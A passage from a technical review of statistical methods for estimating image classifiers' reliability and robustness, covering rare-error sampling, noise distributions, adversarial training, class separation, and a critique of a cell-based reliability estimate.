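In practice the replacement points start as copies and become approximately independent only through M random steps. Each step requires another run of the network, so the number of runs grows with M. The table gives the number of runs needed for a relative error of 10%, assuming that M steps are enough to make the points independent.

| Method | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 100 million | 100 trillion |
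| Splitting with free independent draws | 32,400 | 129,600 |
| Splitting with M = 100 | 2.7 million | 12 million |
| Splitting with M = 1,000 | 27 million | 119 million |

With 1,000 steps, as in Webb and colleagues' first experiment, the saving for an error probability of one in a million shrinks from about 3,000-fold to less than fourfold. It becomes very large only for much rarer errors. Using fewer steps takes less computation but may leave the points clustered around their ancestors, which would make the true error of the estimate larger than the formula gives.

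### Tests of the splitting estimator

Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network had counterexamples and the other 328 did not. Splitting with 10,000 points per level classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling with ten billion draws found no counterexample for 8 of the 172, which wrongly suggested that those properties held. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for plain sampling.

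They then estimated error probabilities around ten test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. On MNIST, 250 steps gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many input values as MNIST images, needed more steps. The largest test used a network of about two million parameters on CIFAR-100, where splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and plain sampling took about an hour. The two methods agreed wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to find them.

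For rarer errors there was no such check. In an experiment on robust training, Webb and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm. These estimates stabilized as M increased and varied little between runs. That is reassuring but not conclusive, since the random steps could miss an isolated pocket of errors surrounded by points with large margins, and repeated runs might all miss it. A reliability claim rarely needs such extreme values anyway, because error probabilities of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁰⁹ contribute practically the same amount to λ.

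Other researchers have since developed faster estimators. Zhao lists one that replaces only the worst point at each stage instead of nine-tenths of the points, and another that uses gradients to choose better steps. The gradient method requires access to the network's internals, whereas the original requires only its output scores. *SCARCE* (2026) compares a newer estimator with splitting on MNIST, again with a quantile of 0.1, and uses the estimate from a million plain draws per image as the ground truth. With that many draws, the relative error is below 10% only where p is above about one in 10,000, so this ground truth is imprecise for rarer errors.

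### Adversarial examples that random sampling misses

Attacks often find an adversarial example in a neighbourhood where thousands of random draws find none. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) measured this on standard image benchmarks by applying 2,000 random perturbations to each image with a known adversarial example and recording whether any of them caused an error. When the random perturbations were up to twice the size of the smallest adversarial one, they caused an error for at most 0.36% of the images on the three problems tested at that size. At up to five times the size, the share was between 2.6% and 13.4%. At up to ten times, it reached 36% to 57%, but on two further problems it was still no higher than 2.5%.

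The cause is largely geometric. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If a classifier's margin rises or falls by as much as any one value changes, an attack that changes every value by ε in the harmful direction can lower the margin by 3,072ε. Random noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε raises the margin through some values and lowers it through others, so most of its effect cancels out. The resulting change in the margin has a standard deviation of ε × √(3,072/3) = 32ε. If the margin at the centre is 320ε, the attack needs only about a tenth of the permitted change in each value to cause an error. Random noise would have to lower the margin by ten standard deviations, which has a probability of less than 10⁻²².

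*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that, for linear classifiers, the random noise needed to cause an error is larger than the adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of input values. Random noise has to be larger because its effects on the classifier's output mostly cancel across input values. The same cancellation helps explain why neural networks, though not linear, can withstand noise and still fail under attack.

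A low p means that noise of the sampled kind will seldom cause an error, so the neighbourhood adds little to λ as long as the noise in operation is similar. A low p offers no protection against an attacker. Webb and colleagues warn that their method may be unsuitable when there is an attacker, because the counterexamples may occupy a region whose probability is below the stopping threshold, or even exactly zero.

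### The distribution inside the neighbourhood

Uniform noise, a common choice for q, changes every pixel independently, whereas a change in lighting moves all the pixels together. The chance that uniform noise will raise all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is 2⁻³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁹²⁵. Uniform sampling will therefore almost never produce an overall brightening, even though every slightly brighter version of the image lies within the neighbourhood.

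An assessor can sample the natural variation instead, for instance by applying one random brightness shift to the whole image. Zhao describes two estimators from 2022 that treat rotations and similar changes this way. The assessor still needs to know how often each shift occurs. Suppose shifts range from −0.1 to 0.1 and the classifier fails above 0.09. If all shifts are equally likely, p is 5%. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, cut off at the same limits, p is 0.09%.

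The estimate also depends on the distribution of the pixel noise. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, tested one ordinary CIFAR-10 network with three kinds of noise at a radius of 0.1. Among images that the network had classified correctly, it kept the right label for 61.7% of the noisy versions under uniform noise, 44.2% under Gaussian noise and 43.2% under Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. If the real noise were Laplace, an assessor who assumed uniform noise without evidence could report an error probability of 38% instead of 57%.

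The right distribution may also differ from image to image. For example, camera noise may be stronger in dark areas, and motion blur may depend on an object's speed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who give these examples in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, argue that assessors rarely know the true distribution and propose a measure for cases where it is unknown.

### An estimator for unknown distributions

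Wang and colleagues measure the lowest probabilistic robustness under any distribution in an admissible set. This value can't be higher than the robustness under any one distribution in the set, or lower than worst-case robustness. If the set contains every possible distribution, including those that put all their probability on a single point, the measure equals worst-case robustness. An assessor therefore still has to justify which distributions are admissible.

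To estimate the measure, Wang and colleagues train a small network to generate harmful noise from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, whose centres, spreads and weights can depend on the image and its label. The procedure generates the noise at low resolution, enlarges it smoothly to image size and squeezes it into the permitted radius. Training adjusts the mixture to lower the classifier's margin on training images. They then compute the score on test images by plain sampling from the trained mixture.

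On CIFAR-10, the standard network ResNet18 kept the correct label for 97.2% of images under uniform noise with a radius of 16/255, and for 76.3% under the learned noise. AutoAttack, a strong attack, found an adversarial example for nearly every image. Across twelve combinations of network and dataset, the networks kept the correct label for between 52% and 87% of images under learned noise, always less than under uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise and more than under attack. All these figures exclude images that the network misclassified before any perturbation.

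The learned score is more cautious than one for standard noise, but it is not a guaranteed lower bound. Noise that may depend on the image can always ignore the image, so allowing the dependence can only lower the true minimum. The estimates move in the opposite direction:

| What the noise may depend on | Score for ResNet18, radius 16/255 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.25% |
| The label | 64.88% |
| The image | 84.17% |
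| The image and the label | 76.27% |

The true minimum in the last row is at most 64.88%, because that row's set of distributions includes those in the second row. The training evidently failed to find the worst mixture, so an assessor who used the reported 76.27% as a conservative figure would underestimate the possible error probability by at least 11 percentage points.

### Adversarial training and random noise

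Developers often make a network more robust by adversarial training, in which they run an attack on the training images and teach the network to label the altered images correctly. Zhang and colleagues examined whether this also lowers the probability of errors under random noise. Their benchmark covers 229 models, seven datasets, ten network architectures and 13 training methods. They measured probabilistic robustness by drawing 100 random samples around each test image that the network had classified correctly.

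The table shows results for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. "Uniform noise" means training on randomly perturbed images, and CVaR training concentrates on the worst of 20 random perturbations per image. PGD is standard adversarial training. KL-PGD is a variant that generates its adversarial examples with a different objective, and AT-PR looks for adversarial examples surrounded by the largest region of other errors. The attack is PGD with 20 steps. The last two columns multiply accuracy by probabilistic robustness, so every noisy version of a misclassified image counts as an error.

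| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Robustness to noise, radius 0.03 | Robustness to noise, radius 0.1 | Overall, radius 0.03 | Overall, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.00% | 97.64% | 61.65% | 92.6% | 58.5% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.05% | 99.12% | 82.32% | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 33.45% | 98.67% | 78.62% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 46.53% | 99.68% | 97.01% | 86.1% | 83.8% |
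| PGD | 83.83% | 49.46% | 99.63% | 96.59% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 48.43% | 99.63% | 96.54% | 87.2% | 84.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also makes classifiers robust to noise, while training on noise does little against attacks. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for methods aimed specifically at probabilistic robustness. Their figures support this for the stability of correct predictions, especially under strong noise.

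Adversarial training looks less favourable for reliability, which also counts errors on the original images. At a radius of 0.03, PGD training raises robustness to noise by two percentage points but lowers accuracy by eleven, and the overall share of correct labels falls from 92.6% to 83.5%. Adversarial training does better than ordinary training only under stronger noise, and even then the results depend on the type of noise. A network trained on Gaussian noise did as well overall as the PGD network under uniform noise with a radius of 0.12 (79.6% against 79.5%), but worse under Gaussian noise of the same radius (65.8% against 76.7%). On this evidence, a developer who expects mild noise and no attackers would lose reliability by choosing adversarial training.

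The 100 draws per image are enough for estimating averages over thousands of images but not for judging one neighbourhood. The benchmark also reports the share of images with at least 99% robustness, meaning that at most one of an image's 100 draws produces an error. An image with a true error probability of 2% would pass this test 40% of the time.

### Text, code and tables

Text has no equivalent of changing every pixel slightly. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) study prompts that ask a language model to write a program. They treat prompts as discrete and sparse, meaning that only a finite number of variants lie within any given distance of the original. Their method generates variants of a prompt, for example by replacing words with synonyms, and tests them in order of distance until the model's output changes too much.

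This produces two distances instead of one radius. If a prompt has variants at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and only the one at 0.4 fails, the largest safe distance is 0.2 and the smallest distance to a failure is 0.4. Paul and colleagues average each distance over a set of test prompts. These averages are not error probabilities, because they don't account for how often users would choose each wording. An assessor who knew those frequencies could calculate p by adding up the frequencies of the variants that fail.

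Tables of data often mix numbers with categories. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) add Gaussian noise to each numerical feature in proportion to its usual spread and round the result where only whole numbers make sense. They leave categories such as a patient's gender unchanged, because changing one would turn the record into a different case.

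## Which label is correct near a test input

A sampling test measures unastuteness only if the central label is correct at every sampled point, but the error from wrong labels is bounded. Let e be the share of points in a neighbourhood where the classifier's label differs from the central one, and m the share where the correct label differs from it. A robustness test measures e but gives no information about m. The classifier is wrong where exactly one of these labels differs from the central one and right where neither does. Where both differ, it may be right or wrong. The true unastuteness therefore lies between |e − m| and e + m. If a test finds that e is 0.1%, and m could be as high as 0.5%, the true unastuteness could be as high as 0.6%.

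### The argument from r-separation

Assessors usually take m to be zero and justify this by r-separation. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) defines data as r-separated if inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart. Suppose x is a photograph of a cat and x′ is an altered version less than r away. Every photograph of a dog is at least 2r from x, so it is more than r from x′. The altered image is therefore closer to x than to any photograph of a dog, so "cat" is the natural label. At radii above r, the neighbourhoods of a cat and a dog may overlap, and points in the overlap would get both labels.

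The definition of r-separation applies only to inputs that can occur. Anyone can fade a photograph of a cat into one of a dog in tiny steps. If every image along the way had a correct label, the label would have to switch between two almost identical images, and r would be zero. So r-separation requires a gap between the classes, filled with images that never occur or belong to no class. A noisy image drawn by a sampling test may well fall in this gap, where the label "cat" is assigned by convention.

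### Measured distances between classes

Yang and colleagues measured the separation of MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers), and Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes of photographs). For each collection, they found the smallest L-infinity distance between any two training images with different labels. For CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, this is the minimum across 1.125 billion pairs. They also found the smallest distance between a test image and a training image with a different label. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, with r as half the smallest distance between training images.

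| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | r | r divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 18 |

Yang and colleagues summarise the separation as 3 to 7 times the usual radius. This fits the first three datasets, but the ratio for Restricted ImageNet is 36. These ratios are for the full separation, 2r. Zhao and colleagues, and later Dong and colleagues, apply the 3 to 7 to r itself, which makes the safety margin look twice as large as it is.

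Dong and colleagues did use the correct values of r in their image experiments, but chose radii close to the limit: 0.3 for MNIST, where r is 0.369, and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, where r is 0.106. Both radii are about three times the usual ones, so the generous ratios from the robustness literature do not apply. If the estimated r for CIFAR-10 fell by 6%, it would no longer exceed the radius.

A separation above zero proves little by itself, because any finite collection without duplicates has one, even with random labels. Yang and colleagues found that the real labels gave a larger separation than random ones, so the distances do reflect the classes to some extent. But L-infinity distance depends only on the pixel value that differs most, and two photographs of different scenes nearly always differ greatly in at least one of their thousands of values. Images can therefore be far apart by this measure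 without looking very different to a person.

### From a sample to the true separation

Yang and colleagues wanted to show that a classifier could be both accurate and robust on standard benchmarks. It is enough for this that the benchmark images are far apart. A reliability assessor needs this separation to hold for every input the classifier may receive, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish that.

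The smallest distance between differently labelled images in a sample tends to overestimate the true one. Adding an image can create a closer pair but cannot remove one, so the estimate never rises as the sample grows. Suppose that inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and that the correct label is A below 0.5 and B above it. The classes touch, so the true r is zero. If an assessor draws n inputs uniformly at random, the closest pair with different labels lies on either side of 0.5, on average about 2/n apart. The expected distance is about 0.02 for 100 inputs and 0.0002 for 10,000. The assessor measures a positive separation at every sample size, so no measurement shows that the true value is zero.

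Zhao and colleagues' toy problems fit this pattern. The estimated r was 0.004392 for a sparse set of points in a square and 0.002001 for a dense one. The two sets come from different problems, so density may not explain the whole difference.

Some ordinary classification problems have no positive r, although both groups of authors believe that one exists for any real problem whose inputs have a physical meaning. A classifier that sorts tumours into those below and above 10 millimetres will be given scans of tumours of 9.99 and 10.01 millimetres, which may be practically identical. Two distant road signs, one reading 30 and the other 80, can produce the same blurred image. No classifier given only that image can be right about both signs, and r is zero.

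An estimate can still be useful when classes touch. In one of the toy problems, Zhao and colleagues divided the square into 250 × 250 cells. If a straight border between two classes ran down the middle of a column, it would cross 250 of the 62,500 cells, or 0.4%. Giving each of these cells a single label would mislabel half its area, so m averaged over the square would be 0.2%. An assessor could accept that when claiming λ is below 5%, but not when claiming it is below 0.1%.

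The benchmark data support a statistical claim that is weaker than r-separation. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lay within 0.212 of a training image with a different label. By the rule for error-free samples, an assessor can be 95% confident that at most about 0.03% of new images from the same source would lie that close. This claim allows close pairs if they are rare, which is also how Yang and colleagues interpret their test-set results. It covers only distances to training images, so new images could still be close to images of another class that nobody has collected.

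Zhao and colleagues suggest monitoring the estimate of r as new labelled data arrive and dividing the input space again when the estimate changes significantly. This is sensible, but it corrects the estimate only after a labelled input has exposed the problem.

### Duplicates and wrong labels

The estimate depends on a single pair of images, so one faulty record can determine it. The SVHN training set contains one image twice, labelled once as "1" and once as "5". The distance between the copies is zero, which makes the estimate of r zero. Yang and colleagues also found a very close pair in which one image clearly had the wrong label. They removed these three records out of 73,257, and the figure of 0.094 applies to the remaining images. In Restricted ImageNet they set aside three pairs of duplicates, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images.

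Other collections have similar faults. *OCCAM* (2024) reports four duplicate images with different labels among 40,000 training images from the 200-class Tiny ImageNet collection, and treats this as a sign of clean data. Four records in 40,000 hardly affect measured accuracy, but any one of them is enough to reduce the estimated r to zero.

Removing a record is reasonable if its label is a mistake. It is harder to justify when the image is ambiguous, because the classifier may receive similar images in operation. The difference matters more outside image classification. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 non-image datasets. Eight were already separated. Three more became separated after 3%, 12% and 17% of their points were removed, and the last two would have required removing 21% and 32%. For the first 11, the paper guarantees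 only that r is at least 0.00001. If an assessor has to discard 17% of the records to obtain a positive r, the conflicts between labels are probably inherent in the classification problem.

Wrong labels can also make the estimate too high. Suppose a "1" and a "7" are 0.05 apart, but an annotator has labelled both as "1". The search for differently labelled pairs will skip them and return a larger distance. Cleaning the closest differently labelled pairs does not correct this error, because this pair is not among them. An assessor who reports r should therefore also report which records they left out, and check the labels of some close pairs that appear to agree.

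### Stable predictions where the correct label changes

In an ordinary adversarial example, the classifier's prediction changes although the correct label does not. The opposite error occurs when someone alters an image until it shows something else, but the classifier keeps its old label. Researchers call the altered image an invariance-based adversarial example.

A robustness test counts an unchanged prediction as a success even where the correct label has changed. Suppose no input in a neighbourhood changes the classifier's prediction, so that e is zero, but the correct label changes for 2% of the points. The true unastuteness is then exactly 2%, and neither further sampling nor a formal proof of stability would reveal it. If the classifier instead predicted the new label at those points, the test would wrongly count them as errors.

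*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tested whether people agree that such changes alter the label. The researchers altered 100 random MNIST test images in two ways, either changing a few pixels by any amount or limiting how much each pixel changed. They showed 40 people 100 images, half of which were unmodified digits and half altered images of both kinds, and compared their labels with those of five models. On the altered images that people labeled differently from the originals, the models that were more robust to ordinary adversarial examples agreed with people less often.

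This result is expected, because training a network to keep its label throughout a neighbourhood also teaches it to keep the label where it should change. Later experiments found the same kind of failure in networks with formal certificates. People assigned the altered images to a different class, but the networks provably kept the same label.

A small change can turn one MNIST digit into another even though the smallest distance between differently labelled digits is 0.737, because that distance largely reflects the contrast between ink and paper. For example, a "1" and a "7" might differ only in the horizontal bar at the top, whose pixels are 0 in the "1" and 1 in the "7", so that the distance between the images is 1. An image with a faint bar of brightness 0.3 is only 0.3 from the "1", and a person might well read it as a pale "7". Under r-separation with r = 0.369, its label is "1". A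 person could recognise such an image even if MNIST contained none like it, and the measured separation cannot rule it out.

The human study does not give a value for m, because the researchers constructed the images deliberately and reported the agreement between models and people only for alterations that succeeded. Independent noise on each pixel would almost never draw a neat bar across a digit, so m is probably very small for uniform noise. It could be larger for natural variation that affects connected areas, such as shadows, reflections or worn paint. An assessor can estimate m by having people label a random sample of the altered images from the test. If all the images in a sample of 300 keep their original label, the 95% upper bound on the average m for the sampled distribution is about 1%.

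### Labels for regions without data

r-separation extends a known label to nearby points, but many parts of the input space contain no labelled data. Zhao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of cell. A normal cell contains data points that all have the same label, which becomes the label of the cell. A cross-boundary cell contains points with different labels, and the method sets its unastuteness to 1, the most cautious value. An empty cell contains no data. The method draws random points from it, runs the classifier on them and uses the most frequent prediction as the correct label.

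The cautious treatment helps only where the data show a border. If a border runs through a cell with no data points, or with only a few that all lie on one side, the cell still gets a single label.

Using the classifier's predictions to label its own test cases requires an assumption about its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. With two classes, this means that more than half its answers in the cell are correct, so with enough samples the vote finds the right label. If the assumption fails, the recorded unastuteness is wrong in a systematic way:

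| True unastuteness of a two-class cell | Label chosen by the vote | Recorded unastuteness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Correct | 0% |
| 10% | Correct | 10% |
| 40% | Correct | 40% |
| 60% | Wrong | 40% |
| 90% | Wrong | 10% |
| 100% | Wrong | 0% |

The two-pixel network illustrates the last row. It labels an image "dog" whenever x₂ is below 0.25 and x₁ is larger than x₂. Suppose that every image in the cell where x₁ runs from 0.45 to 0.55 and x₂ from 0.05 to 0.15 shows a cat. The network is wrong everywhere in the cell, so the true unastuteness is 1. An assessor with no labelled data draws 1,000 points from the cell, and the network labels all of them "dog". Under the vote, "dog" counts as the correct label, so the recorded unastuteness is zero, with a 95% upper bound of 0.3%.

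More thorough checking makes the false result look more convincing. With a million points, the upper bound falls to 0.0003%. Interval bound propagation proves that the predicted label is stable, because "cat" scores at most 0.70 and "dog" at least 0.80 throughout the cell. If cells like this one receive 1% of operational inputs, the estimate of λ is too low by 0.01.

With more than two classes, a classifier can do better than random guessing in a cell and the vote can still choose the wrong label. Random guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time. If a classifier labels 20% of the points in a cell correctly and mislabels the other 80% as "dog", it satisfies the assumption, but the vote chooses "dog" and the method records an unastuteness of 20% instead of 80%. The method needs the correct label to be the most common prediction in every cell, which is a stronger condition than the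 stated assumption.

If a cell has a single correct label, the vote never overstates the errors in it, regardless of the number of classes. The recorded unastuteness is one minus the share of the most frequent prediction, and the correct label's share cannot exceed the share of the most frequent prediction. Underestimates in different cells therefore cannot cancel out, and the total is either too low or exactly right.

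Dong and colleagues recognise that the assumption is strong if the input space contains regions where the classifier performs worse than random guessing. They assume that errors in empty cells are rare because the classifier generally performs well. But high average accuracy on labelled data is weak evidence of accuracy in cells without any, and if the assessment dataset resembles the training data, the classifier also had the least to learn from in those cells.

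Smaller cells make it more plausible that each has a single correct label, but they also leave more cells empty. Halving the side of the cells in a square produces four times as many cells with no more data points to fill them. The dense toy problem had 250,000 cells and the sparse one had 62,500. An assessor who chooses a smaller r out of caution therefore has to rely more heavily on the vote.

### Other ways of finding the correct label

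Dong and colleagues suggest either developing a way to detect the regions where the classifier fails badly or paying people to label them. They give no costs, but labelling every cell in the sparse toy problem would take 62,500 labels, or about 174 hours at ten seconds each. The same number of labels would be enough to run the direct test on operational inputs that the cell method is meant to avoid. If the classifier made no errors, that test would show with 95% confidence that λ is below about 0.005%.

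Checking a sample of the votes requires fewer labels. The assessor draws empty cells at random, with probabilities proportional to how often operational inputs fall in them, and a person labels one image from each. If the person agrees with the vote in all of 300 cells, the assessor can be 95% confident that wrong votes account for at most about 1% of the operational inputs that fall in empty cells. If these cells receive a tenth of all operational inputs, wrong votes could make the estimate of λ too low by at most about 0.001. Reducing this bound to 0.0001 would take about 3,000 labels. The check therefore needs the fewest labels when most operational inputs fall in cells that already contain labelled data.

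Human labels have limits too, because many images in a small enough cell may be meaningless to a person. People also make mistakes under time pressure. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that images altered to mislead many vision models also influenced the labels people gave when they had little time to look. Annotators should therefore have enough time, and several people should label each difficult image.

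Another option is to copy the label of the nearest known image, which requires no new labels. Yang and colleagues prove that if the distribution is r-separated, assigning each point to the nearest class gives the right label within r of every input. But the proof uses the distance to every possible member of a class, and they note that the nearest image in a finite dataset may give a different answer. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls the resulting problem misalignment, where an image is closer to one from another class than to any from its own. This can happen even when the classes are well separated. If a label is copied over a distance greater than r, r-separation does not support it.

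A second classifier can also supply labels, but this requires training it and running it on every sampled point. When the two classifiers disagree, a person can decide. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two networks trained on similar data may make the same mistake. Some images mislead many models at once, so such shared mistakes are possible. In a simulator, the label comes from the description of the scene, but someone has to build the simulator and show that its images resemble those in use.

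The most cautious solution, which needs no labels, is to set the unastuteness of every empty cell to 1, as the method already does for cells that visibly cross a border. If empty cells receive 5% of operational inputs, the estimate of λ is then at least 0.05, however well the classifier performs elsewhere. That figure would be too high to be useful for most safety applications, but the assessor can see from it how much of the claim depends on unchecked labels.

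## Combining neighbourhood results into one reliability estimate

The cell method that Zhao and colleagues published in 2021 combines the local results into a single figure for λ. If m cells cover the input space without overlapping, Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the unastuteness of that cell, then

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m = Σ Op_i λ_i

This equation is exact. The calculation for the road-sign classifier had the same form, with three kinds of weather in place of the cells. In practice an assessor has to estimate both Op_i and λ_i for every cell.

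The method's running example comes from a student competition that Siemens ran in 2021. An assessor chooses a region S of the unit square and a probability distribution over the square, then draws points at random from that distribution. Points inside S are red and all others are green. Contestants train a classifier on the labelled points and give an upper bound on the probability λ that it will misclassify the next point. The assessor's distribution is the operational profile, so the points are a sample from that profile.

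If red stands for a stop signal, labelling a red point green could cause an accident, while labelling a green point red only causes a delay. Dong and colleagues count both kinds of error. According to Siemens, a bound of 0.001 or lower could be enough for some safety-related applications, but safety-critical ones need a much lower bound.

### Dividing the square into cells

Zhao and colleagues assume that the problem is r-separated and that the data are sufficient to estimate r. For the running example, they estimate r at 0.004013 and choose square cells with sides of 0.004. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, each with an area of 0.000016. They assume that all points in a cell share one correct label, which follows if the estimate of r is right.

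r-separation is doubtful in the Siemens task, because the two classes touch at the edge of S unless the distribution happens to leave a gap along the whole edge.

With the chosen cell size, the precaution of setting the unastuteness of cross-boundary cells to 1 can also take effect only when new labelled data arrive. In the data used to estimate r, points with different labels are always more than 0.004 apart, so they cannot share a cell.

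### Estimating how often each cell occurs

Most cells contain no data, so counting the points in each would give a probability of zero nearly everywhere. The method uses kernel density estimation instead, which replaces each data point with a smooth hill of probability and averages the hills. Zhao and colleagues use Gaussian hills. In two dimensions the estimated density at a point x is

density(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−d_j²/2h²) / (2πh²)

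where n is the number of data points, d_j is the distance from x to data point j, and h, the bandwidth, sets the width of the hills. The bandwidth in the running example is 0.2, chosen by a search for the value that best predicted data points left out of the estimate.

Suppose there are only three data points, at distances of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 from the centre of a cell. Their hills are 3.98, 2.41 and 0.54 high at the centre, so the estimated density there is the average, 2.31. Multiplying by the cell's area gives Op_i = 2.31 × 0.000016 = 0.000037. The average cell has a probability of 1/62,500, or 0.000016, so this cell is 2.3 times as likely as average.

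To estimate the uncertainty in the density estimate, the method repeatedly resamples the original data points with replacement and estimates the density again from each new dataset. The spread of the results gives the variance of Op_i.

This step needs no labels, which makes the data cheaper to collect, but it assumes the data represent the operational profile. The Siemens task guarantees this, but real training sets often contain equal numbers of each class, however often each class occurs in use. Dong and colleagues suggest correcting such data by weighting the points or generating new ones, with help from experts or records of similar products.

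### Estimating the errors in each cell

The method then estimates each cell's unastuteness by plain Monte Carlo sampling, assuming that inputs are uniformly distributed within the cell. It labels empty cells by a vote among the classifier's own predictions, which assumes that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.

With n draws, the variance of the estimate is λ_i(1 − λ_i)/(n − 1). For images the researchers use adaptive multilevel splitting instead.

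### Adding up the cells

Because every Op_i and λ_i is now an estimate with a variance, the sum has a variance too. The method assumes that all these estimates are independent of one another. Writing E for an estimate's mean and V for its variance, the formulas are

E[λ] = Σ E[λ_i] E[Op_i]

V[λ] = Σ ( E[λ_i]² V[Op_i] + E[Op_i]² V[λ_i] + V[λ_i] V[Op_i] )

A sum of many independent terms roughly follows a normal distribution, so the upper bound with 97.5% confidence is

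upper bound = E[λ] + 1.96 √V[λ]

This invented problem has only three cells, so it can be worked by hand. Cell A contains labelled data, cell B is empty and gets its label by vote, and cell C contains data points with different labels. The assessor draws 1,000 points each from A and B. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Cell | Probability of use | Errors in 1,000 draws | Unastuteness | Share of λ | Share of variance |
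|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.79 (0.02) | 2 | 0.002 (0.0014) | 0.00158 | 0.00000125 |
| B | 0.20 (0.02) | 40 | 0.040 (0.0062) | 0.00800 | 0.00000219 |
| C | 0.01 (0.002) | no draws | 1 (0) | 0.01000 | 0.00000400 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.01958 | 0.00000744 |

For cell B, the three terms of the variance are

0.04² × 0.02² = 0.00000064

0.20² × 0.0062² = 0.00000154

0.0062² × 0.02² = 0.00000002

which add up to about 0.0000022. The standard deviation of λ is √0.00000744 = 0.0027, so the upper bound is 0.0196 + 1.96 × 0.0027 = 0.025. Cell C supplies only one input in a hundred but about half of λ, because the method counts all of its inputs as errors.

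### The published results

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the running example and to two further sets of points in a square, one sparse and one dense. The average cell unastuteness weights every cell equally, so it would equal λ if the operational profile were uniform.

| | Running example | Sparse data | Dense data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated r | 0.004013 | 0.004392 | 0.002001 |
| Side of a cell | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
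| Number of cells | 62,500 | 62,500 | 250,000 |
| Training error | 0.0005 | 0.0037 | 0.0004 |
| Test error | 0.0180 | 0.0800 | 0.0079 |
| Average cell unastuteness | 0.002982 | 0.008025 | 0.004739 |
| Estimate of λ | 0.004891 | 0.008290 | 0.005249 |
| Printed variance | 0.000004 | 0.000014 | 0.000002 |
| Printed 97.5% bound | 0.004899 | 0.008319 | 0.005252 |
| Seconds per cell | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

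At these speeds the running example takes about 42 minutes and the dense one 2.8 hours.

In the running example, the estimate is 64% higher than the average unastuteness. Dong and colleagues explain that most errors occur at the border between the classes, which runs through the middle of the square, where the data are densest. In the sparse example, the profile is nearly flat, so the two figures are almost equal.

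The printed variances do not fit the printed bounds. A variance of 0.000004 means a standard deviation of 0.002, which would put the bound for the running example at 0.0088. The printed bound, 0.004899, results only if 0.000004 is already the standard deviation. The other two examples show the same pattern:

| | Printed bound | Recalculated, column read as standard deviation | Recalculated, column read as variance |
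|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.004899 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 |
| Sparse data | 0.008319 | 0.008317 | 0.0156 |
| Dense data | 0.005252 | 0.005253 | 0.0080 |

Rounding explains the differences in the last digit. The column headed "variance" therefore almost certainly contains standard deviations, and the bounds are correct according to the method's formula.

### Comparison with test error

If the test points come from the operational profile and were not used in training, test error is an unbiased estimate of λ. The method assumes that its data represent the profile, and the Siemens task guarantees that they do, so an ordinary random test set should meet both conditions. The cell estimate and the test error should then agree, apart from sampling error.

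The cell estimate is considerably lower than the test error, at 27% of it in the running example, 10% in the sparse one and 66% in the dense one. All three printed bounds are also below the test error.

Chance could explain the gap only if the test sets were small. In a test set of 500 points, an error rate of 0.0180 would mean nine errors, with a 95% interval for λ from about 0.008 to 0.034. The cell estimate of 0.0049 is well below this interval. For the sparse data, 500 test points would contain 40 errors, compared with about four if the cell estimate were correct. The gap for the dense data could more easily be due to chance, because with 1,000 test points, a classifier whose λ was 0.0052 would make eight or more errors about one time in six.

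Robustness cannot make λ lower than the expected test error, because the two are the same quantity. A classifier that mislabels 1.8% of the inputs it receives does so however stable its labels are. If the cell estimate is much lower than the test error, at least one of the figures used to calculate it is probably wrong. Dong and colleagues instead take an average unastuteness below the test error as a sign that the classifier is robust, and describe their estimate as a middle point that represents reliability under the operational profile.

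### Why the cell estimates may be too low

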